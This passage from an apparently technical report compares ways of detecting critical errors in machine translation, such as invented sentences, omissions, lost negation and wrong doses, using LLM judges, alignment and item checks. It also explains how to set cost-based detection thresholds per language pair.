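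The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. A longer prompt that listed the five categories raised GPT-4o's score from 0.33 to 0.41 on the 2021 data, but GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and its F1 for critical errors fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The longer prompts told the models to answer "no error" when uncertain, which may explain the fall. That is the wrong default for a hospital, which would rather have a translator check a doubtful dose.

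GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it, so 0.33 is a poor guide to what is possible now. GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-4o-mini in the nine-language comparison suggests that a current model would do better on the 2021 data. But the October 2026 study found that LLMs agreed with people less often about minor errors than about major ones. A tester should run the planned model on natural examples before relying on either result.

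### Choosing a detector and a threshold

The choice of detection method should depend first on which change would do the most harm. The suggestions for negation and reversed roles are based mainly on how the methods work, because there is little evidence from natural translations.

| Change to catch | Detector to try first | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sentence | BLASER, or an LLM judge in high-resource languages | False alarms on slang and very short text |
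| Added phrase | Word alignment | One-word additions, and idioms that need extra words |
| Missing passage | Reversed ALTI, or alignment from the source side | Short omissions |
| Lost negation or reversed roles | LLM judge, or entailment in both directions | Low-resource languages |
| One wrong name, dose or date | The item check | Items missing from its lists |

Two different detectors usually find more errors than one. When Vasileva and Sim pooled all their test data, the quality model alone had a recall of 0.33 and CheckAlign 0.77. Accepting a flag from either detector raised recall to 0.88, with a precision of 0.77. Combining two similarity models would probably help less, since they tend to miss the same errors.

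The threshold should depend on what a missed error would cost. If p is the probability that a translation contains the error, flagging it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a hospital considers a missed overdose 999 times as bad as an unnecessary review, it should flag any translation with more than a 0.1% chance of containing an overdose. If missing a harmless addition is only four times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold is 20%. Benkirane et al. and Vasileva and Sim both set thresholds to maximise an F-score, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others.

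A LaBSE similarity or an LLM's "90% sure" is not a probability in this sense. It is more practical to collect translations with known critical errors, sort them by score and set the threshold where the detector catches the required share. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the detector must then catch every one of 59 independent errors that were not used to set the threshold. The tester also needs a sample of ordinary translations to measure how many false alarms the threshold produces, which depends heavily on how rare errors are.

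The threshold has to be set separately for each translation direction. Where HAT covers a language pair, its development set is a good place to start for hallucinations, and the organisation can add its own documents to cover the errors on its list. For a language with no labelled examples, using the German–English threshold would be a guess, so a qualified translator should review every critical text until there are enough examples to set a threshold for that language.
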